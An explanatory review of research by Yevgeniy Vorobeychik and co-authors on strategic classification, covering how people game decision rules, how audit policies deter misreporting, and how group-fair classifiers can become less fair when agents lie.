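# Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and co-authors on strategic classification: audits, fairness and recourse

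## Classifiers that people try to game: the problem before 2020

Strategic classification is the part of machine learning that deals with people who know, or can guess, the rule that will decide about them, and who adapt to it. For example, a bank may use a classifier, a rule that takes in facts about a loan applicant (the features, such as income, debts and savings) and returns a yes or a no. An applicant who knows that savings count for a lot, and that the bank copies the figure from the form, has an obvious reason to write down a larger one. Households that need housing face a similar temptation. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik explain in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) that agencies rank these households partly on government records, such as welfare payments, and partly on what they report about themselves, such as a history of alcohol or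 drug use. Following economists, researchers in this field call the bank or agency the principal and the applicant the agent.

Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, has written about this problem with several co-authors since 2020. Their papers use a model from 2015 and depart from two 2018 papers on fairness, and are hard to follow without that earlier work.

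### The standard game

The model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which opens with an example from school admissions. Children whose parents own more books do better at school, so the number of books in the house ought to help an admissions office predict who will succeed. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody reads. Keeping the rule secret is a weak defence, because rules leak, outsiders can work them out from past decisions, and regulators sometimes require disclosure. Hardt and colleagues therefore assume that everyone knows the rule, and work out how well the decision-maker can still do.

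They treat the situation as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other side sees it before responding. The principal publishes a classifier f. An agent with true features x may then present different features x′, and pays cost(x, x′) for the change. If acceptance is worth 1 and refusal 0, the agent picks the x′ that makes

f(x′) − cost(x, x′)

as large as possible. An agent whom the rule already accepts stays put. An agent whom it refuses looks for the cheapest features that would pass, and moves to them if they cost less than 1. (Hardt and colleagues score refusal as −1 and acceptance as +1, so in their paper the limit is 2.) The principal wants the final decision to match the agent's qualification as it stood before the move.

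Suppose a bank scores applicants in whole points from 0 to 100, and those with a true score of 60 or more will repay. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant and each extra point costs 0.05, so an applicant will buy up to 19 points to get one. If the bank sets its cut-off at 60, everyone with a true score from 41 to 59 inflates it and gets a loan that the bank did not mean to give. If the bank moves the cut-off to 79, only applicants with a true score of at least 60 will find it worthwhile to reach it, so the bank again lends to exactly those who will repay. However, good applicants with true scores from 60 to 78 must now pay for points that carry no information.

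Hardt and colleagues prove that a version of this shift works for a whole family of costs, which they call separable. In the simplest case, each set of features has a value that is the same for every agent, and moving from a lower-valued set to a higher-valued one costs the difference. Anyone willing to move to some accepted set would also be willing to move to the lowest-valued accepted set, so only the value of that set affects who gets in. The principal can therefore replace any rule with "accept everyone whose features have a value of at least t" and lose nothing. A sample of past cases is enough to choose t well, even when the true line between good and bad applicants is computationally hard to learn.

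When costs can take any form, however, getting close to the best achievable accuracy is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. The authors also tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little. For the costs in that test, they used their own rough estimate of what a spammer loses by changing a message.

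The model makes two strong assumptions, that the principal knows what every change costs the agents and that the agents fully know the rule they face. In a March 2025 survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata points out that people seldom have full information about the rule, and that researchers have not agreed on how to model what people do know.

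### Lying and improving

In the game above, every move by an agent hurts the principal, because none changes the agent's underlying qualification. These moves are of two kinds. Someone who reports savings that do not exist is misreporting, since the stated features are false and the true ones stay the same. An agent can also change a feature for real without changing the qualification, like the parents with the full attic, who really do own the books but have not improved their child's prospects. Vorobeychik and his co-authors write mostly about misreporting.

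Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025), in *To Give or Not to Give?*, distinguish misreporting from recourse, a real change in an agent's features that reverses a refusal. Recourse changes the agent's true features and, with them, the probability that the agent is qualified, while misreporting leaves that probability unchanged. In their model, the bank gains 1 if a borrower repays a loan and loses 1 if the borrower defaults. Suppose a refused applicant would repay with probability 0.4. Lending to this person is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to the bank. If the applicant lies and gets the loan, the bank takes on that expected loss without knowing it. If the applicant instead pays off a debt, and this raises the probability to 0.7, the same loan is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so the bank benefits from lending and the applicant gets the money.

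Misreporting tends to produce false acceptances. The people with a reason to lie are those the classifier would otherwise reject, and a reasonably accurate classifier rejects mostly unqualified people. Some liars, however, are qualified applicants whom the classifier would have wrongly rejected.

Recourse helps the principal only if the feature the agent changes causes the outcome rather than merely indicating it. Podimata contrasts a student who studies more with one who switches to a weaker school to gain a better class rank. Both make a real change, but only the first becomes a better candidate. If the bank sees only the application form, it also cannot tell whether an applicant has paid off a debt or left it out. The applicant will choose whichever is easier, which is why Vorobeychik and his co-authors later used audits to make honesty the better option for the applicant.

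### Three rates and the gap between groups

A classifier can be accurate overall and still treat groups of people differently. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021) measures this with three rates. The positive rate is the share of all people the classifier accepts. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people it accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it accepts. Unfairness is the absolute difference between the two groups in whichever rate the principal chooses. Here is a made-up case with 100 people in each group.

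| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 60 | 40 | |
| Qualified people accepted | 48 | 24 | |
| Unqualified people | 40 | 60 | |
| Unqualified people accepted | 12 | 6 | |
| Positive rate | 60/100 = 60% | 30/100 = 30% | 30 points |
| True positive rate | 48/60 = 80% | 24/40 = 60% | 20 points |
| False positive rate | 12/40 = 30% | 6/60 = 10% | 20 points |

Whether a classifier shows a gap between groups depends on which rate is compared. A classifier could accept 80% of the qualified and 30% of the unqualified in both groups and still have a positive rate of 60% in group A and 50% in group B, because a larger share of group A is qualified.

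The gaps also change when people lie. If eight more unqualified people in group A get accepted by misreporting, and nobody in group B does, group A's false positive rate rises from 30% to 50%. The gap between the two groups' false positive rates doubles to 40 points, while the true positive rates stay the same. A fairness check on honest data, such as the table above, would not reveal this.

Estornell and colleagues assume throughout that agents cannot lie about their group membership, and that the classifier can use this information in training but not in decisions about individuals, where using it is often illegal.

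### Fairness and gaming by 2019

Two teams presented papers on this at the same conference in January 2019. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) dropped the assumption that everyone can game a classifier equally easily. For example, only some families can pay for test preparation, but the principal has to publish one rule for all.

In the earlier bank example, if an extra point still costs 0.05 for group A but twice that for group B, members of group A can add up to 19 points and members of group B only 9. A cut-off of 79 then sorts group A perfectly, and a cut-off of 69 does the same for group B. At 74, group A gets in from a true score of 55 and group B only from 65, so the bank lends to some people in group A who will not repay and turns away some in group B who would. Hu and colleagues prove that every cut-off a sensible principal would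 consider produces only false acceptances in the lower-cost group and only false refusals in the higher-cost group, whatever weight the principal puts on each kind of error. The proof assumes the cost ordering and a true standard for the higher-cost group that is no higher than for the other. With several features, they prove the result for linear costs.

Hu and colleagues prove that the natural remedy, subsidising the group with the higher costs, can harm members of both groups. In one worked case, the principal pays about 44% of that group's costs. More of its members can then reach a high bar, so the principal benefits from raising the cut-off from about 0.40 to 0.55 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Some people in both groups end up worse off, and only the principal ends up better off. The proof shows only that such cases exist, though the few examples given do not look especially contrived.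 Hu and colleagues say themselves that subsidies do not always have this effect.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) studied the effects of defending against gaming. They measured the social burden, which is the average cost a qualified person must incur to be sure of acceptance. For example, three good applicants with true scores of 60, 70 and 80 incur no costs at the naive cut-off of 60. At the robust cut-off of 79, their costs are 0.95, 0.45 and 0, an average of 0.47. In a group with the same scores but twice the cost per point, the average is 0.93, so the robust cut-off creates a gap of 0.47 between equally creditworthy groups.

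Milli and colleagues prove that accuracy trades off against the burden on qualified people for any cost function in which getting worse costs nothing and getting better costs more the further one goes. As the cut-off rises from the naive level, accuracy under gaming improves up to a peak and then declines, while the burden never falls. Any gain in accuracy over the naive rule therefore comes with a heavier burden. The gap in burden between groups also widens when one group faces a higher cost for each step or its qualified members start with lower scores. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, which meets the second condition. Milli and colleagues used real scores but assumed that the cost of raising them was linear, with a slope they varied, and the data do not directly show anyone gaming.

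### The authors and their two departures

Andrew Estornell and Vorobeychik, both then at Washington University, wrote the first papers in the series with Sanmay Das of George Mason University. Yang Liu of the University of California, Santa Cruz, joined for the work on fairness. By 2025 Estornell had moved to ByteDance's research arm, and Yatong Chen of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems was the lead author of the work on recourse.

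Hu and colleagues had shown that gaming produces inequality, and Milli and colleagues had shown that making a classifier robust to gaming does too. In both papers the principal wants accurate decisions and has no fairness goal. By then, though, researchers had built many group-fair classifiers, which give up some accuracy to narrow a gap like those in the table, and had mostly tested them on people who do not react. Estornell, Das, Liu and Vorobeychik compared such a classifier with a conventional one, trained for accuracy alone, and let agents misreport to both. They found that the group-fair classifier is sometimes less fair than the conventional one, as measured by the rate it was built to equalise.

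Their other departure concerns what deters people from lying. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), which he wrote alone, Vorobeychik argues that nearly all the usual versions of strategic classification are mathematically the same problem as evading a spam or malware filter, because both involve finding a change to the input that flips the output at a low enough cost. The two fields mostly assume different cost functions, which he attributes to convention and mathematical convenience. He thinks incentives and scarcity are what distinguish strategic classification. An applicant for housing is not an enemy of the agency and might well tell the truth if lying brought no benefit. When places are limited, whether one household gets in also depends on what all the others report.

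A fixed cost per point fits this setting badly, because writing a very false figure on a form takes no more effort than writing a slightly false one. A liar risks being caught, so Estornell and colleagues replace the cost of changing features with the chance of an audit, a check that reveals the truth. Suppose the resource is worth 1, the principal audits a report with probability p, and a liar who is caught loses the resource and pays a fine c. A lie that would otherwise succeed is then worth (1 − p) − pc. With a fine of 1 and a 30% chance of an audit, the lie is worth 0.4, so the liar expects to gain. At 50%, it is worth 0. This value doesn't depend on the size of the lie, whereas in the cut-off example a 15-point lie cost three times as much as a 5-point one.

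Audits also change how the principal can use a feature that is easy to fake. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), who are not part of this group, describe a lender who asks applicants to state their assets. Among honest people, the figure predicts repayment well. If the scoring rule is the lender's only tool, as it was in the earlier models, the lender has to give the figure less weight or ignore it, and honest applicants with savings lose the credit they deserve. A lender who can check some of the forms may be able to keep using the figure.

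## Whom to audit so that people tell the truth, 2020 to 2026

A lender or housing agency can check only some of the forms it receives, so it has to choose which ones. Estornell and colleagues studied this choice in their 2021 AAAI conference paper on audits, which consists of theorems and has no experiments on data.

### The audit game

Each of n agents has known features, which the principal can read in its own records, and self-reported features, which only the agent knows. The principal publishes a score that combines the two. It then gives a resource either to everyone who scores at or above a fixed cut-off (threshold allocation) or to the k highest scorers (top-k allocation). The resource is worth 1 to every agent.

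1. The principal announces an audit policy, a rule that gives each report's probability of a check once all the reports are in. It can check at most B reports.
2. Each agent learns its own features. It knows the score, the policy and how common each set of features is in the population, but not the features of the other agents.
3. All agents report at the same time.
4. The principal carries out its audits, which always reveal the truth. A liar whom it catches loses the resource and pays a fine c.
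5. The principal hands out the resource among the remaining agents.

The principal wants to minimize the incentive to lie. Estornell and colleagues measure this incentive by ε, the most that any agent can expect to gain by lying while all others tell the truth. They call a policy optimal if no other policy has a smaller ε.

Without audits, the principal has to ignore the self-reported features. Suppose two households have identical records, but honest answers would get one accepted and the other refused. The second household can copy the first one's answers without penalty. To remove the incentive to lie, the principal has to treat the two alike whatever they answer, so it loses all the information the answers could have provided.

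### Equal odds for every suspicious report

Under threshold allocation, the agency can judge some reports from its own records without an audit. A report is certainly true if every household with the same records would pass the cut-off, because lying could not have helped. It is certainly false if its combination of records and answers never occurs in the population. An accepted report is suspicious if a household with the same records could have a true score below the cut-off. Reports that score below the cut-off need no audit because the household gains nothing from them.

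A small example in the paper can be put in terms of housing. An agency houses anyone who reports being homeless. Every household with a shelter stay on record is homeless, while other households may or may not be. If one household of each kind claims to be homeless and the agency can audit only one, it should audit the one without a shelter stay.

With many suspicious reports, the optimal policy is to audit all of them with equal probability. To see why, take a household whose true score is below the cut-off, so that honesty earns it nothing. If it lies its way over the cut-off and faces an audit with probability q, the earlier formula for the value of a lie gives

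(1 − q) − cq = 1 − (1 + c)q.

Because the size of the lie does not matter, the most tempting lie is the one with the lowest audit probability, and that lie determines ε.

The principal should therefore make the lowest audit probability as high as possible. With B audits and G suspicious reports, the average probability over those reports cannot exceed B/G (or 1, if there are more audits than suspicious reports). The lowest probability cannot exceed the average, and auditing every suspicious report with equal probability makes the two equal, so no policy can do better.

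Sure lies are an exception, because the principal can audit them with certainty without making any other lie safer. ε is defined on the assumption that everyone else is honest, so at most one report is false, and a sure lie must be the only one.

An agent does not know how many suspicious reports the others will send in, so it has to average over the possibilities:

ε = 1 − (1 + c) × (expected audit probability).

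Suppose there are three agents and one audit, and an honest report is suspicious with probability 0.5. An agent who submits a false but plausible report faces these odds.

| Suspicious reports from the other two | Chance of this | Liar's audit probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1/2 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.083 |
| Expected audit probability | | | 0.583 |

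Without a fine, ε is 1 − 0.583 = 0.417. A fine of 0.5 reduces it to 1 − 1.5 × 0.583 = 0.125, and at a fine of about 0.71, agents no longer gain by lying. The calculation is simpler in a large population. With 1,000 agents, 250 audits and a 0.6 chance that a report is suspicious, the audits are spread over about 600 reports. Each report has a probability of about 0.417 of being audited, and agents no longer gain by lying once the fine reaches 1.4.

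The policy is simple to state, but sorting the reports can be hard. For each report, the principal must determine whether some other set of answers can occur with the same records and would score below the cut-off. Estornell and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard in general by constructing a population in which answering the question means deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. When the check is quick, the whole policy can be computed quickly. A form with ten yes-or-no questions has only 1,024 possible sets of answers, so an agency could try them all.

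### When there are only k places

The argument for equal audit odds fails when places are scarce. If the principal catches a liar among the top k, the next agent in line takes the place, so auditing one agent changes another's chances. Lies also differ in value, because an agent cannot be sure that a given report will make the top k. A small lie that seldom wins a place needs less auditing than a large one that nearly always does.

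Finding the optimal policy is now NP-hard even with four agents, a uniform population, and reports that are certainly true and that the principal can recognize immediately. The proof constructs a case in which some lies are worth so little that the principal should not audit them, and identifying those lies is the hard part.

Estornell and colleagues therefore analyse a simple substitute, which audits each of the top k with probability B/k. They prove that its ε exceeds the best possible one by at most

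max(0, 1 − (1 + c)B/k).

With 100 places and 20 audits, this bound is 0.8 without a fine, 0.6 with a fine of 1, and 0 with a fine of 4. The guarantee is weak unless the fine is large, since the resource is worth only 1. In an example with three agents, two places and one audit, the loss comes as close to the bound as one likes. High scores are so rare there that the principal should always audit an agent who claims one, but the simple policy does so only half the time. The example seems to need ties that always go against the would-be liar.

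Auditing the top k equally is optimal under a stricter standard, called dominant strategies. Under this standard, the principal limits what an agent could gain by lying whatever the others report, rather than what it gains on average when they are honest. Once the other reports are fixed, an agent knows whether the truth would win a place and whether the lie would. As before, every lie that turns a loss into a win is worth the same, so the earlier argument applies. But the standard is hard to meet. With 100 places, 20 audits and a fine of 1, an agent who needs the lie to win a place can still gain 0.6 from it.

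### Measuring the incentive that remains

A principal may know the best audit policy without knowing ε, the incentive to lie that remains under it. Estornell and colleagues prove that computing ε is #P-hard, even with two agents and a uniform population. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

Their proof uses vertex covers, which are sets of nodes that touch every link in a network. Each agent has one known yes-or-no feature per node, which marks whether the node is chosen, and one self-reported yes-or-no answer. Under the score, the principal accepts an agent if the chosen nodes form a vertex cover and the answer is yes. With one audit, the best policy is trivial. The principal audits the accepted agent, or tosses a coin to choose between them if it has accepted both.

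A liar's chance of being audited depends on how often the other agent is acceptable, which depends on the number of vertex covers. In a triangle of three linked nodes, 4 of the 8 possible sets are covers. Half of the agents with such a set would honestly answer yes, so the other agent is acceptable with probability 0.25. The liar is then audited with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, and without a fine ε is 0.125. Anyone who could compute ε for a large network could use it to calculate the number of vertex covers, and no efficient method for counting them is known.

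This matters less in practice, because a principal can simulate many populations and average a liar's audit probability across them. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, so 10,000 simulations give an error of about 0.01. Simulation cannot distinguish an ε of exactly zero from a very small one, though an agency would rarely need to, and Estornell and colleagues prove that even approximating ε to within a constant factor is NP-hard.

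For threshold allocation, an exact answer requires only the probability that an honest report is suspicious, which goes into the sum in the table. This probability can be computed efficiently when the score is linear, piecewise linear or logistic and the features follow a convenient distribution, such as a uniform or exponential distribution. For top-k allocation, the method needs a uniform population and measures ε only for the policy of equal audits.

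With normally distributed features, the principal can only approximate the probability that a report is suspicious. In the example with 1,000 agents, an error of 0.0004 in that probability shifts ε by about 0.0003 × (1 + c). The paper gives a far smaller figure, and that figure does not appear to follow from its formula for ε.

### Three assumptions about agents and audits

The model assumes that the principal knows the population. Equal auditing under a threshold only requires knowing which combinations of records and answers can occur, not how common they are. A mistake about which combinations can occur does more damage. If the agency wrongly believes that every household with a shelter stay on record is still homeless, it never checks those households, and the ones that are no longer homeless can lie about it without being caught.

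Ebrahimi and Franceschetti consider a principal that has to learn about the population by auditing. They measure its regret, the total shortfall against the best fixed policy. With one feature that agents can fake, regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3) in the worst case, and as √T when the gains from faking are spread smoothly enough. Over a million rounds, regret is roughly 10,000 or 1,000 respectively, so the average regret per round is small in both cases. These rates do not apply directly to minimising ε, because their principal pays for each audit and values deterrence.

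The model also assumes that an audit always exposes a lie, and does so before the agent has enjoyed the resource. If audits exposed only 80% of lies, the fine that stops lying in the three-agent example would rise from 0.71 to 1.14. Late audits are worse. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, study a planner who can audit only after handing out the resource, when the winner has already had the benefit. In the three-agent example, the fine alone would then have to deter the lie, and it would need to be about 1.71. (Audits that accuse honest people are a separate problem, which comes up again with recourse.)

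Finally, lying is free in the model, although forging a payslip takes effort. Estornell and colleagues suggest adding such costs as an extension. Costs make deterrence easier but undermine the case for equal audit odds. In an example from Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, faking an income costs 0.3 and faking an asset figure costs 0.2. If acceptance is worth 1, the fine is 1 and an applicant has no honest way to qualify, their rule calls for auditing income claims with probability 0.35 and asset claims with probability 0.40. With free lies, both would need 0.5. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also prove that dividing a fixed number of audits among features is NP-hard when applicants differ in which features they can fake. The problem becomes tractable if the principal only wants to deter faking and can buy any number of audits at a set price.

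### When agents expect others to lie

The assumption that everyone else is honest matters most, because each additional lie makes the other lies less likely to be audited. In the three-agent example with a fine of 1, lying is worth 1 − 2 × 0.583 = −0.17 when the other two agents are honest. If any agent can produce a suspicious report and the other two report whatever gets them accepted, all three reports are suspicious. The audit probability then falls to 1/3, and the same lie is worth 1 − 2/3 = +0.33. In this example, universal honesty and universal lying are both stable outcomes at any fine between about 0.71 and 2.

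Economists had found the same problem in taxation. In *Tax Riots*, Bassetto and Phelan (2006) study a government that can audit only a limited share of households. It designs its tax scheme by the standard method, which guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own report). They prove that, with enough households, the same scheme has a second equilibrium in which everyone claims a low income. This happens partly because the audits are spread over more low-income claims, and partly because the optimal scheme provides more insurance when many households report hardship, which makes a false claim more attractive. One of their remedies lets poor households bet on whether others are lying, but it requires households to predict each other very precisely.

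Sanmay Das, a co-author of the 2021 paper, later took up the problem with two other colleagues. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume that agents will settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal. Their agents belong to m ordered types, such as levels of need, and each may claim any type. Claiming type k brings pay(k). The principal audits that claim with probability p_k, and a liar whom it catches owes pen(k), which is at least as large as the payment. A false claim of type k is therefore worth

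pay(k) − p_k × pen(k)

to anyone who makes it. The principal cares about how well payments match true types, how much it pays out and collects in penalties, and what the audits cost.

All liars make whichever false claim is worth most, and agents who would earn more than that by being honest stay honest. As Das and colleagues illustrate in their slides, a principal who audits only the top claim moves the liars to the claim below it. Suppose three claims pay 1, 2 and 3, and the penalties are 2, 3 and 4. If the principal audits the top claim heavily and ignores the middle one, agents of the lowest type make the middle claim and get 2. To keep them honest, the principal must audit the middle claim with a probability just above 1/3 and the top claim with a probability just above 1/2. Either lie is then worth slightly less than the 1 they get for honesty, and auditing only one of the claims more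 than this has no further benefit.

The algorithm builds on this idea of equalising the value of lies, but it also considers policies that let some agents lie. When nearly everyone belongs to the top type, for example, the principal can do better by letting the rest claim it too. The algorithm goes through each possible combination of a lowest honest type and a single false claim that all lower types will make. For each combination, it sets the audit probabilities so that this claim is worth slightly more than any other lie. The principal's payoff is linear in the value of the favoured lie, so the algorithm checks only the two ends of the allowed range. With ten types that leaves 110 candidate policies, and the algorithm picks the one with the best worst-case payoff.

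The result is very nearly optimal, and sometimes no exact optimum exists. In one of the paper's examples with two types, the low type is indifferent between honesty and lying when the principal audits high claims with probability 1/4. In the worst equilibrium at that probability, every low type lies and the principal's payoff is 0.25. With slightly more auditing, everyone is honest and the principal's payoff can approach 1.875 but never reach it.

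Das and colleagues also ask whether the principal gains by waiting to see how many agents make each claim before it sets the audit probabilities. They find no advantage when the principal pays for each audit, provided that penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments. A penalty of repaying the money plus a fixed fine meets this condition. Each agent in their model is too small to affect the totals, so it responds only to the audit probabilities it ends up facing. Waiting therefore creates no new equilibria, though it can rule out bad ones. A carefully chosen fixed policy can also rule out the bad equilibria, with almost no loss.

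If the number of audits is fixed and too small, everyone lying is an equilibrium under every audit policy. For a decision that either accepts or refuses, their threshold becomes B ≤ n/(1 + c). With n = 1,000 agents and B = 250 audits, the fine c must exceed 3 before any policy can rule out that equilibrium. A fine of 1.4 was enough in the earlier calculation, which assumed everyone else was honest.

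Das and colleagues show that the principal should still audit all accepted claims with the same probability, as in the 2021 theorem, if it wants only to minimise the incentive to lie and the decision is yes or no. They leave open the cases of finite populations and imperfect audits. In their model, payments do not depend on how many others make the same claim, so the results fit loans or benefits better than allocating a fixed number of homes.

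## When a group-fair classifier becomes the less fair one, 2021 to 2026

A principal that cannot audit enough to keep everyone honest has to accept some misreporting, which may help one group more than another. A group-fair classifier can therefore end up less fair than a conventional one, as Estornell and colleagues reported in their 2021 preprint *Unfairness Despite Awareness* and in a NeurIPS workshop poster. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents*, extended the result to many more kinds of classifiers and misreporting. Both papers trace the problem to classifiers that become fairer by rejecting members of the better-off group instead of accepting more members of the other group.

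### Reversals and the cost of a lie

The group-fair classifier maximises

(1 − α) × accuracy − α × gap,

where α is the weight on fairness, between 0 and 1, and the gap is the one between the groups in the principal's chosen rate. For positive, true positive and false positive rates, capping the gap at a fixed level amounts to the same thing as choosing a weight.

Each agent has a manipulation budget m, the highest cost of misreporting that it will bear. An agent who would otherwise be refused misreports if some accepted report costs at most m. A fairness reversal occurs at budget m if the group-fair classifier has a smaller gap than the conventional classifier on honest data, but a gap at least as large when agents misreport. The definition counts ties, but the authors set aside the case where m is so large that everyone can be accepted by misreporting, in which the two classifiers always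 tie.

Estornell and colleagues consider two families of costs for lying. Under feature-monotonic costs, the cost rises with the distance between the report and the truth, perhaps because a large lie is more likely to fail an authenticity check. Under outcome-monotonic costs, it rises with how much better qualified the lie makes the agent look, and a lie that makes the agent look worse has no cost. This would fit a lender that audits the most promising applications more often.

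### How a higher cut-off backfires

Suppose two groups of equal size have scores x between 0 and 1. Scores in group A have density 2x, so most are high, and scores in group B have density 2(1 − x), so most are low. A cut-off t accepts a share 1 − t² of group A and (1 − t)² of group B. The gap in positive rates is therefore 2t(1 − t), which is widest at t = 0.5 and falls to zero at t = 0, where the rule accepts everyone, and at t = 1, where it accepts nobody.

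Suppose that a person with score x is qualified with probability 0.02 + 0.8x, whatever the group. Accepting someone improves accuracy if this probability is above one half, so the most accurate cut-off is 0.6, which leaves a gap of 0.48 between the two groups' acceptance rates. If the principal wants a gap of at most 0.32, it can move the cut-off to 0.2 or to 0.8. It picks 0.8, because that lowers accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, compared with 12.8 for 0.2. The new rule counts as fairer, but it reduces group A's acceptance rate from 64% to 36% and group B's from 16% to 4%.

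If everyone can overstate their score by up to 0.3, a true score of 0.3 is enough to pass the conventional cut-off, and 0.5 is enough to pass the fair one. The gap becomes 0.42 for the conventional classifier and 0.50 for the group-fair one, so the group-fair classifier is less fair. The table gives the same calculation for other budgets.

| Budget m | Conventional: effective cut-off | Gap | Accuracy | Group-fair: effective cut-off | Gap | Accuracy |
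|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 70.8% | 0.8 | 0.32 | 67.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 70.0% | 0.7 | 0.42 | 70.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 67.6% | 0.6 | 0.48 | 70.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 63.6% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 70.0% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 42.0% | 0.2 | 0.32 | 58.0% |

The two rules differ in who gains from lying. At a budget of 0.3, people with true scores between 0.5 and 0.8 pass the fair cut-off by lying. They make up 39% of group A and 21% of group B. Under the conventional cut-off, people with true scores between 0.3 and 0.6 pass by lying, and they make up 27% of group A and 33% of group B. Lying therefore widens the fair rule's gap by 18 points and narrows the conventional rule's gap by 6. When the principal raised its cut-off, it refused many members of group A who were just below the new one, and they can easily pass by lying.

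If qualified people are more common, the same cap has the opposite effect. Suppose the probability that someone with score x is qualified is 0.18 + 0.8x. The most accurate cut-off is then 0.4, and lowering it to 0.2 reduces the gap from 0.48 to 0.32 with the least loss of accuracy. Lying lowers both effective cut-offs towards zero, and the gaps shrink as they fall. If people can add 0.1 to their scores, the gap is 0.42 for the conventional rule and 0.18 for the fair one. The fair rule has the smaller gap at every budget until both rules accept everyone.

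Whether the fair rule becomes selective or inclusive depends on who is near the conventional cut-off. Group A makes up 60% of the people with a score of 0.6, so raising the cut-off from there removes more of group A than of group B. At 0.4 it makes up only 40%, so lowering the cut-off lets in more of group B. Estornell and colleagues gave a general version of this condition in the preprint. If the most unfair cut-off lies below the most accurate one, some range of weights α makes the fair classifier selective. (The lemma behind this places the most accurate cut-off where the chance of being qualified equals the population average, but its proof gives one half, which is correct. In the first example, the average would put the cut-off at 0.5 instead of 0.6.)

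### When a reversal has to happen

With a single feature and feature-monotonic costs, selectivity is sufficient for a reversal. Estornell and colleagues prove this by treating misreporting as a lower cut-off applied to honest data. The fair classifier's cut-off starts above the conventional classifier's and never drops below it as the budget grows. Both cut-offs eventually fall to a level where the gap disappears for good, at the latest when everyone is accepted. The conventional classifier reaches that level first, so the fair classifier is the less fair one while its cut-off is still just above that level, where there is a gap.

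Selectivity is also necessary for a reversal if error and unfairness are unimodal, so that as the cut-off rises, error has a single low point and unfairness a single peak. Suppose the fair cut-off is lower than the conventional one. If it is also below the peak of unfairness, lying only moves it further from the peak, and the conventional classifier always has the larger gap. A reversal would require both cut-offs to be above the peak. But then the principal could improve both accuracy and fairness by raising the fair cut-off towards the conventional one, so it would not have chosen that fair cut-off.

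With several features, the fair classifier is "more selective" if it accepts only people whom the conventional one also accepts. Under feature-monotonic costs, misreporting extends both classifiers' accepted regions by the same distance, so the fair region stays inside the conventional one and is slower to cover the whole population. Under outcome-monotonic costs, everyone who misreports imitates the accepted person who looks least qualified. Each classifier then works like a single cut-off on the probability of being qualified, so the one-feature argument still applies. Greater selectivity is sufficient for a reversal under both kinds of cost. The proof that it is also necessary covers only outcome-monotonic costs and again requires error and unfairness to be unimodal.

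The 2023 theorems, which hold for every cost function in the two families, are much stronger than the results in the 2021 preprint. In the preprint, the authors proved the one-feature result only for populations in which the chance of being qualified and the advantaged group's share each cross a reference level once as the score rises. For several features, they showed only that some cost function produces a reversal, which is a weak result because that function can be designed to fit the two classifiers. They also had a result for linear classifiers with distance as the cost.

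Accuracy can reverse as well. Misreporting only turns refusals into acceptances, so a classifier that starts out too strict can take on some extra acceptances before its accuracy suffers. In the table, the fair rule becomes more accurate than the other classifier at budgets above 0.1 and less fair at budgets above 0.2, so at 0.3 each classifier is worse than the other at the goal it was built for. The authors prove that selectivity leads to an accuracy reversal at some budget when there is one feature, or several features with outcome-monotonic costs. The preprint's proof covered only data that a cut-off can separate perfectly, and only large enough budgets.

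Reversals are a danger mainly when the weight on fairness, α, is moderate. When fairness is measured by positive rates, Estornell and colleagues prove that the fair classifier is selective only up to a certain α, which depends on the population and can be zero. In the first example, an α of about 0.21 produces the cut-off of 0.8. From about 0.24 upwards, the best rule is to refuse everyone, which is perfectly fair and gives nobody a reason to lie. A principal that wants to keep most of its accuracy will choose a smaller α, and so runs a greater risk of a reversal.

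### Simulated lies on five datasets

The 2023 experiments use five standard datasets, which cover the incomes of working adults (Adult), crime in American communities (Community Crime), bar exam results (Law School), school mathematics grades (Student) and creditworthiness (Credit). The groups differ by gender, race or age. The authors compared four kinds of conventional classifier with three fair methods. The conventional classifiers were logistic regression, support vector machines, neural networks and gradient-boosted trees. Among the fair methods, Reductions and GerryFair build fairness into training, while EqOdds adjusts the predictions of a finished classifier. A search algorithm then looked for a successful lie for each agent, whose budget limited the distance between the true and reported features.

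Estornell and colleagues found that reversals were common but not universal, and that they often occurred over a wide range of budgets. They illustrated the role of selectivity with three classifiers that each use two features. The figures are acceptance rates on honest data.

| Dataset | Group | Conventional | Group-fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men | 63% | 42% |
| | Women | 45% | 39% |
| Community Crime | White | 84% | 62% |
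| | Non-white | 26% | 23% |
| Law School | White | 64% | 62% |
| | Non-white | 35% | 51% |

On Adult, the gap shrinks from 18 points to 3 because the classifier refuses a third of the men it used to accept, and women lose out slightly too. Community Crime shows the same pattern. The authors report reversals in these selective cases. On Law School, most of the improvement comes from accepting more non-white students, and the fair classifier stays fairer over a broad range of budgets. (The authors write that both groups' rates rise on Law School, but by their own figures the white rate falls by two points.)

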